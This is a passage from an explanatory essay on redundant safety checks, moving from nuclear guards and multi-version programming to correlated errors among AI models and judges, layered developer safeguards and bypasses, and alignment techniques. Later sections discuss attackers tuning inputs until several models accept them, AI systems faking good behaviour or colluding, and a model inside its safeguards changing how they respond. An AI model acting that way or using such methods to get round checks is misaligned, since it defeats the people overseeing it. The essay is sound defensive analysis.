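The first two terms together are the chance that at least one engine destroys the others. The last is the chance that every engine stops without damaging the others, which still brings the aircraft down. If p is 10 per cent, far higher than for any real engine, the risk of a crash is 10 per cent with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two and 11.5 per cent with three. Two engines are also best if p is very small. According to Sagan, Boeing used such an analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

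In the beta-factor model, extra checks eventually stop helping, but here each extra check adds its own chance of disaster. An insider among the guards is the equivalent of the exploding engine. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. In 1984 two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her, after officials had strengthened her security mainly against outside attackers. An approver who can only refuse a payment adds much less danger than a guard with a gun or an employee with the keys.

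Guards can also relax because they count on one another, which Sagan calls social shirking. Spare pumps don't have this problem because the presence of one doesn't change how hard another works. *Redundancy and Reliability* uses a mathematical model to show that this free-riding can make a team less reliable as it grows.

The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking greater risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would affect the first ring. Four senior managers at the manufacturer withdrew their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold stiffened both. Other scholars blame pressure to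 launch or NASA's habit of accepting small departures from safe practice, so the case does not prove that the spare ring caused the decision to launch. In the payment example, a finance director might overcompensate by raising the agent's spending limit because there are three other checks.

In his published reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn agrees that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance. He adds that a site that expands its force quickly may also weaken performance by overworking its guards, checking recruits less carefully, shortening their training or holding down their pay. Interviews with guards suggested that some American nuclear plants had done such things after 2001.

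But more guards can make each one more effective. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule. Against three attackers, one accomplice among the guards would put a force of five in serious trouble but make little difference to a force of twenty.

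Bunn's main objection is that nobody knows how strong Sagan's effects are. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard working alone is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every member. Bunn compares this with models in which each addition removes 15 or 5 per cent of what remains, and with one in which a lone guard is only 10 per cent effective but each guard improves by a fifth with every addition, up to ten guards. If a force fails only when all its members fail, and they do so independently, its effectiveness works out as follows:

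| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% | Each improves by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

The best number of guards is two in Sagan's version and at least six in the version on the right. Bunn finds Sagan's curve implausible because many sites around the world employ large forces, and their experienced managers evidently do not think that guards become useless once there are six. That is reasonable, though these managers might be slow to notice shirking at a site that nobody has attacked.

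Bunn also questions using a single figure for effectiveness, because a force that would reliably defeat three attackers may have little chance against ten. Regulators therefore specify a "design basis threat", the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. A larger threat generally calls for more guards, even if each becomes somewhat less alert.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Only infiltration by insiders made security fall as the site hired more guards. Shirking alone wasted money, and when combined with infiltration it made the damage worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security at first, but the managers kept opening risky facilities until the site became vulnerable. The infiltration problem disappeared when the site increased its capacity to supervise guards as it hired more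 of them. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In an earlier version of the model, Ghaffarzadegan never let shirking reduce a guard's effectiveness below 55 per cent, which ruled out the collapse in Sagan's version from the start.

Bunn would rather collect data. American nuclear sites already hold exercises in which mock attackers with laser weapons try to break in, and researchers could compare how well guard forces of different sizes do. But guards know when an exercise is taking place and are unlikely to shirk during it. Bunn recommends that independent teams design the exercises, since guards may be unwilling to consider that shirking affects their own work.

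## How independent are checks built from AI models?

A company that uses a second AI model to catch an agent's mistakes might buy the two models from rival developers, hoping they will make different mistakes. Software engineers once had the same hope for programs written by separate teams.

### Twenty-seven programmers

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program, for an imaginary anti-missile system, tested radar readings against fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

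Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates would occur if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

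Knight and Leveson blamed the shared errors on the difficulty of the problem rather than on an unclear specification, since they had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. The program had to decide, for example, whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one student remembered only one of these cases. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

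Some supporters of voting among programs disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating it. The original paper had concluded only that such a system may be less reliable than it would be if its programs failed independently, not that voting was useless.

### The same experiment with AI agents

Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never delivered the required program, five delivered one that crashed and four delivered one that gave wrong answers.

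In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Most of the rest failed a few hundred times, and one failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the problem, because about 85 of the 115 are chance overlaps with the worst program, which failed so often. Among the 13 Pascal programs, about three joint failures would be expected, but there were 419. The Python programs also had 419, as did the Rust programs.

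The number recurs because a single error caused nearly all of the failures. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If two points are 10 centimetres apart and the third is one millimetre off the midpoint of the line between them, a circle with a radius of about 5 centimetres contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 125 centimetres. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on these 419 inputs.

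Elsewhere the specification was ambiguous. Two conditions involve an angle that a programmer can measure on either side. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires programs to compare numbers with limited precision, so borderline cases can come out differently. Some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because they measured the opposite side from the reference program. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle rule, but the circle error looks more like the mistakes of 1986, when programmers misunderstood the geometry of a condition that was clear enough. The distinction matters because a clearer specification can correct a misreading in every program at once, whereas a vote among the programs may only confirm it.

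### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and let each group decide by majority. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 (68 per cent) never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. No group failed more than 419 times, so voting also removed the danger of relying on the one very bad program.

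Voting lowered the mean mostly by removing nearly all of the failures outside the 419 shared inputs, which made up about 230 of the 387. The other 157 or so came from the circle error, and voting reduced them by only a sixth, to 131. A vote corrects an error only if most of the voters do not share it. On the shared inputs, 37.5 per cent of the programs failed, and 31 per cent of the groups contained at least two of these programs. If more than half of the programs had shared the error, voting would have made failures on those inputs more common.

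The company in the payment example requires all its checks to approve, which is stricter than requiring a majority. Only 816 of the groups, or 4.7 per cent, consisted entirely of programs with the circle error. In the other groups, at least one program would have given the right answer, and somebody could have investigated the disagreement.

The experiment covers only one specification, with one program from each combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more broadly, on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models were given three styles of prompt and wrote solutions in five languages. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, combined the rest in groups of three or five, and counted a group as correct if its majority passed every test for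 the problem.

Single solutions were correct 88 per cent of the time, and voting raised this to 90 per cent in groups of three and 91 per cent in groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with those voting would have produced if the solutions had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43 per cent of the possible gain and groups of five 44 per cent, which implies that independent solutions in groups of five would have been correct about 95 per cent of the time.

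Using different models helped most. Groups of three from a single model achieved 27 per cent of the possible gain, while groups that mixed models achieved 44 per cent. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped. So a company that asks the same model twice in different words will probably gain little from the second answer.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty solutions and found that some contained the same mistake even though they failed different tests. In one problem, 34 faulty solutions showed 16 different patterns of test failures, yet most relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. Comparing test results alone would make such solutions look more diverse than they are.

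The most reliable pair of models, at 97 per cent, did worse than its better member, which was correct 98 per cent of the time by itself. In the replication, too, a group could not have improved on OpenAI's Codex alone, because none of its 11 accepted programs ever failed. A group protects someone who does not know which program is best, but someone who does know may do better to use that program alone, at least if the only alternative is a majority vote.

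Nogueira's benchmark for independence treats all tests of a problem as equally difficult, so part of the shortfall comes from tests that are hard for every model. The study also left out the largest models and the problems that nearly every model solved or failed.

### Panels of judges

The company's second model judges what the agent proposes rather than writing programs. Developers now widely use models as judges to grade answers, select training data and monitor other systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how useful a panel of such judges is. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of statements and decided, for example, whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the most common human answer as correct.

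Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of "effective votes", the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. On the main dataset r was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

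The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent as a panel. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, well short of the near certainty expected from nine independent judges.

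Kohli sorted the items by how much the human labellers had disagreed and found that this explained only 7 per cent of the shortfall, or 13.5 per cent with a finer sorting. This does not refute Eckhardt and Lee's theory that checks fail together because some inputs are harder than others. The theory concerns difficulty for the models, and an item that is easy for people may be hard for models. Scoring against the human labels also means that, where people disagree about a sentence, nine models that share a defensible minority reading all count as wrong.

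A panel can still be better than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check product descriptions for online shops. By the same formula, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of them. The gain came from having a few judges that made different errors, and adding another prompt to a model already on the panel helped little.

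Most of these models are no longer the best available. In a more recent comparison, *FinGREAT* (2026), models sorted passages from financial documents into categories. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from rival developers, each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share two or three.

If a company had used one of the two models to check the other, the checking model would have been right on only 8 of the 35 passages (23 per cent) that the other got wrong. The company could not have predicted this from the checking model's accuracy on all passages, which was 93 per cent. *FinGREAT* does not identify the cause, and some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous passages. At least one of the 44 models tested was right on all but two passages, but a company would have had to know which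 model to believe.

A high correlation between models' errors can also overstate how much their faults overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. Some of that correlation comes from surprising events rather than shared faults, because the study defines an error as the difference between the forecast probability and what happened. Two sensible forecasters who each give an unlikely event a 10 per cent chance will both have a large error if it happens, even if they reasoned independently.

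### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Measuring similarity is harder than it looks because accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

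Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 per cent. When both were wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time, which adds 1.3 points and brings expected agreement to 65.3 per cent. If the models actually agree on 80 per cent of the questions, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

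The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final answer. Two models that assign 51 and 49 per cent to the same option nearly agree, even if they choose different answers.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

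Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. For questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Across 349 models on another, with more options per question, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

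Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite among models that write code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Their manual analysis suggests one reason is that weaker models commonly made some simple errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, that the strongest models avoided. The studies also count different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Whether models become more alike as they improve may therefore depend on the task.

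Two better models may both be wrong less often even if their mistakes are more similar. Suppose two models each err on 20 per cent of cases and share half of those errors, so both are wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their successors each err on 5 per cent of cases and share 70 per cent of those errors, both are wrong only 3.5 per cent of the time. The company is safer overall, but the second model now catches 30 per cent of the first one's errors, down from 50 per cent.

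### Judges that favour familiar answers

An AI judge may also be too lenient towards work that resembles its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. Each model tended to prefer its own summaries to those written by other models and by people. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better also increased their preference for it, which suggests that recognition contributes to the bias.

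Newer models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the authorship hidden. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other seven models' rankings of that answer.

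By this standard, all eight models ranked their own answers too high, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from about a third of a place for Qwen 3.8 to nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. Naming the author of each answer slightly reduced the bias, so the judges were probably responding to style or content rather than to a name. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to disagree with the other seven.

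Switching to a different model from the same developer may not make a check more independent. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open-weight models, which anyone can download, and never asked a judge to assess its own answers. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Judges could also predict text from their own family more easily, word by word, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61 per cent. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the favouritism, though the study does not prove causation. A larger flaw was that the judges changed their verdict in 55 per cent of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

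Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even across model families. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key, and the correlation between their marks and the similarity of mistakes averaged 0.84. Much of this arose because similar models were also more accurate, but after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

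This happens partly because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as right when another model gives it. In the payment example, if the agent and the second model both treat emailed changes of bank as common among suppliers, the second model will accept the agent's reasoning. None of these studies tested whether a judge approves harmful actions more readily when a related model proposes them, but the results give the company another reason to show the second model the original message as well as the agent's account of it.

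### Where the similarity comes from

Training data is the most widespread dependency shared by models from rival companies, because most developers train on large parts of the same public internet. If many web pages repeat a false claim or an insecure way of writing code, many models will learn it. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62 per cent of the programs had security flaws and that the models made broadly the same errors. Changing supplier does little to avoid these shared errors, and anyone who plants misleading text where several developers will collect it may affect all their models.

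Two products from different companies may also be adapted from the same base model. Kim and colleagues found that when two Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. That is unsurprising, since one was the other extended to handle images. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87 per cent of their joint errors, and the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two, so a customer who bought both for diversity would have had almost no warning that they shared so many errors.

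Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, can have a similar effect. Developers usually do this to get similar performance more cheaply. The new model may copy the older one's mistakes along with its abilities, even if the two have different designs and owners. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude such relationships, but two developers could still have imitated the same third model.

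After initial training, developers teach models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, often by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer. If several developers reward the same habits, their models may refuse the same harmful requests and accept the same disguised ones. The evidence is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that this tendency is stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but their result concerns general knowledge and reasoning, not refusals.

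The company can create more shared dependencies by giving both models the same instructions, search tool or supplier database. Ghanem points out that choosing another vendor does not remove these dependencies either. A fixed payment rule or a telephone call differs more fundamentally from the agent than another language model does, because neither relies on training from the same text.

Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes. To find out, researchers would have to change one cause at a time, for example by training two equally capable models on completely separate data. Goel and colleagues call making models less similar without making them less capable "a challenging open problem".

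### How much a different model helps

Three of the studies compare closely related checks with more distant ones, using different measures:

| Measure | Same model, family or agent system | Different ones | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain from three-way voting (Nogueira and colleagues) | 27% | 44% | 100% |
| Correlation between judges' errors (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0 |
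| Pairs of faulty programs that failed on exactly the same inputs (Ron and colleagues) | 65% | 55% | Almost none |

Pairs of different models consistently do better than pairs of similar ones but still fall well short of independence, so the product rule overestimates how well either kind of pair works. By the formula for effective votes, two judges from the same model family in *SynthAVE* were worth about 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families were worth about 1.5.

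Lower correlation between models' errors does not guarantee fewer joint errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open-weight models from five families and reports that mixing families lowered the correlation between errors "but not the blind spot". A second model from another family may be wrong more often, which can cancel the benefit of using a different family. The company also cannot tell from the models' agreement whether they are both right or both wrong.

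### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

All these measurements cover mistakes the models made when nobody was trying to fool them. The researchers used fixed or randomly generated tasks and did not search for inputs that would defeat two models at once. A thief attacking the company's payment system would search for such inputs.

In the replication, the 419 shared failures made up only about one in 2,400 of the random inputs. But anyone who knew about the circle error could have sent only inputs that triggered it, and a group in which two programs had the error would have failed every time. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program must accept, than on ordinary ones. An attacker is likely to try extreme inputs, though the researchers chose theirs to test the programs thoroughly, not to make them fail together.

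However, two models that make similar mistakes on ordinary questions will not necessarily be vulnerable to the same attack. They might both misread an ambiguous contract but respond differently to a manipulative message. Two models that rarely make the same mistake might also share a weakness that ordinary questions never reveal. Ghanem warns that an input designed to deceive one model may also work on another with the same ancestry, which is a reason to check where the models came from as well as how often they disagree.

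If anyone can buy access to the models the company uses, the thief can also practise on them, revising a forged message until both models accept it, without triggering an alarm at the company. Practising against the telephone call is harder because each attempt risks alerting the supplier.

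## Do AI developers' safety layers fail separately?

A thief who practises on the company's models must first get past the checks that the models' developers built. The leading developers say they layer several checks, for the same reason the company layers checks on a payment.

### The layers around Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's safeguards have to keep that skill from criminals without blocking ordinary programmers' work.

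According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), no single safeguard is a perfect defence, but the combination makes the model very difficult to misuse. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation as it happens and block requests or answers that look harmful. When they block something, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The company later reviews conversations for patterns of misuse.

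Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wider margin causes more false alarms but fewer misses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that requests fall back to Opus 4.8 in under 5 per cent of sessions. The margin also limits the damage when somebody fools a classifier slightly, because most of the requests that then get through are harmless ones inside the margin.

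Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to bypasses, so it tries to make bypasses narrow or expensive. A narrow bypass unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. If each bypass costs 10,000 pounds to develop, an attacker with ten tasks would have to spend 100,000 pounds on narrow bypasses, but only 10,000 on a universal one that covers all ten. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that scores a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack then takes and how easily other people can obtain it.

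In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards for a borderline kind of request, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic already knew about that technique, so the figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier would block a new one. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days because an attacker can spread a job over many sessions and accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming. A system that checks each conversation and then discards it would miss this. Stored data can also reveal that someone is using a customer's stolen password. But many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model whose developer kept their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*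 describes a replacement in which the customer can store the data under its own encryption keys while Anthropic's automated systems analyse it. Warnings go straight to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

This arrangement suits a company when a thief has stolen its password, but it would work less well against a dishonest employee on the team that receives the warnings. Until the replacement is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors for internal business applications without any data retention, so there is no stored record of that use to search later.

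Anthropic's post gives no figure for how often a harmful request gets past both the trained refusals and the classifiers, so whether they fail separately has to be inferred from their design. Both layers work from the words of a conversation, and the same company decides what both should treat as harmful. If its definition leaves out a dangerous task, both may let the task through, much as CrowdStrike's checks all relied on one mistaken file. A request that closely resembles ordinary defensive work is also likely to be hard for both to classify.

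The search through stored data uses different evidence. Twenty requests that look harmless one at a time may look like an attack when an analyst sees them together. This makes the search the layer most like the telephone call in the payment example, but it may find misuse only after the harm has happened.

Dung and Mai point out that OpenAI also lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and that Google DeepMind invoked it in a 2025 paper when discussing how to prevent misuse. The paper also covers the possibility that a model has harmful aims of its own. Its plan combines training meant to prevent such aims with monitoring and access controls meant to limit the damage if the training fails. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 is more specific because it concerns a product already on sale, but a customer could not calculate a joint miss rate from any of the three companies' accounts.

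### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Without such measurements, researchers can at least ask which conditions would defeat each layer and whether the same conditions would defeat the others. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques that aim to make an AI system safe through its training or design. Their paper first appeared in 2025 and was formally published in July 2026.

Three of the techniques fit easily into how developers train models today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the rating, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to outperform the supervisor.

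The other four are less established or work differently. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and adjusts it. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats.

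Dung and Mai then asked whether each technique has a real chance of failing under each of seven conditions. In the table, "prone" means yes, a dash means no, and a question mark means they were unsure.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | – | – | – | ? | – | Prone | Prone |
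| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | – | ? | – |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Prone | Prone | Prone | – | Prone | – | – |
| AI systems collude | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | – | ? | – |
| Training on one bad habit causes misbehaviour elsewhere | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | – | – | – |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | – | – | – |
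| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | – | Prone |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical columns, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. If a developer used all three, five of the seven conditions could still defeat every layer. Adding debate would reduce the five to four, while adding representation engineering instead would reduce them to two. Debate and representation engineering are a promising pair because they share only one weakness, the failure of good behaviour to carry over to new situations. But nobody has yet shown that debate can be built into the training of a leading model.

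Dung and Mai based these scores on their own judgement, not on measurements, and call their analysis highly exploratory. Their text also differs from their table in three places. In the text, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to faked good behaviour and to collusion, and that Scientist AI is prone to failure at extreme capabilities. They conclude that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses and recommend them, but according to the text, iterated amplification has four weaknesses and representation engineering only two.

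Two techniques that share a weakness can still fail separately. Suppose models learn to fake good behaviour in 20 per cent of possible futures, and in those futures each of two techniques fails half the time, independently of the other. If neither fails in the other futures, each has a 10 per cent chance of failing overall, and both fail 5 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The second technique therefore halves the risk. If the failures were fully independent, it would cut the risk tenfold, to 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). The shared condition here corresponds to the well-made forgery in the payment example.

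The table also covers each condition separately. If both arose at once, a sudden jump in capabilities could defeat debate while faked good behaviour defeated representation engineering, so both methods could fail even without a shared weakness. This is plausible because a more capable model may also be better at faking good behaviour.

Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety testing and regulation, though they consider these promising additional layers. Their findings therefore apply to Fable 5's trained refusals but not directly to its classifiers or the search through stored data. If a model has learned to fake good behaviour, a classifier that examines its answers may still catch a harmful one, but only if it can recognise the harm, so the difficulty of judging work beyond the judge's ability may affect this layer too.

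### Can an adversary make the layers fail together?

Some critics object that this analysis borrows from the wrong fields. Correlation describes how often layers happen to fail at the same time, but an intelligent adversary can make two failures coincide even if they would almost never do so by chance. On this view, a low correlation that may reassure the operator of a nuclear plant should not reassure anyone facing a capable attacker, least of all when the attacker is an AI system cleverer than the people who built its safeguards.

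The objection is right about averages, because a thief can send only well-made forgeries, even if they are rare in ordinary fraud. It is less fair to Dung and Mai, because faked good behaviour and collusion are things an adversary would do.

But an adversary can choose which request to send, not how the layers respond to it. A capable adversary may find a request that fools both layers, but only if one exists. In the payment example, a thief who sent only hard requests got past two checks with the same weaknesses 16.8 per cent of the time, but past two with different weaknesses only 0.41 per cent of the time. So different weaknesses still help against an adversary, but the defender has to measure the worst case instead of the average.

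The worst case is hard to measure because an adversary may invent a kind of request that nobody has tested. Testers learn more by attacking the whole stack at once, as an adversary would, than by testing each layer alone. Anthropic has outside researchers attack Fable 5 and invites others to submit the bypasses they find. It reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But as Anderson's panel warned in 1972, a failed attack is evidence only about the team that tried it.

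An attacker also has to spend effort searching for a way through. A safe with two dials of 100 positions each has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a thief needs at most 200 attempts, because the dials can be solved one at a time. Layers similarly protect best when an attacker cannot tell which one blocked an attempt. Telling users why their requests were blocked helps honest users, but it may also let an attacker work on one layer at a time. Keeping records for 30 days helps the defender, because the attempts become evidence.

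This reply is weakest when the adversary is the AI system inside the safeguards. A developer's own model may have helped write the classifiers, may have information about what the monitors detect, and may work on the computers that store the logs. It would then have a way to change how the layers respond, which an outside thief lacks. Layers stay separate against such an adversary only if it has no access to some of them. One way to arrange this is to have another organisation run a check.

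### An evaluator inside the company

METR is a nonprofit organisation that tests the most capable AI models and assesses the risks they pose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's and would publish its assessments. Anthropic explained that it cannot share all its safety evidence with the public because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can examine that evidence and publish a conclusion.

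The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen people.

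METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

METR also compared Anthropic's private risk report with the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version, released in August, described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought the overall figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was literally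 consistent with that number but understated the acceleration, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could find this because it saw the original evidence and not just a summary, like the second model that reads the supplier's message for itself. The finding came nearly four months after 15 July, which is slow for a warning.

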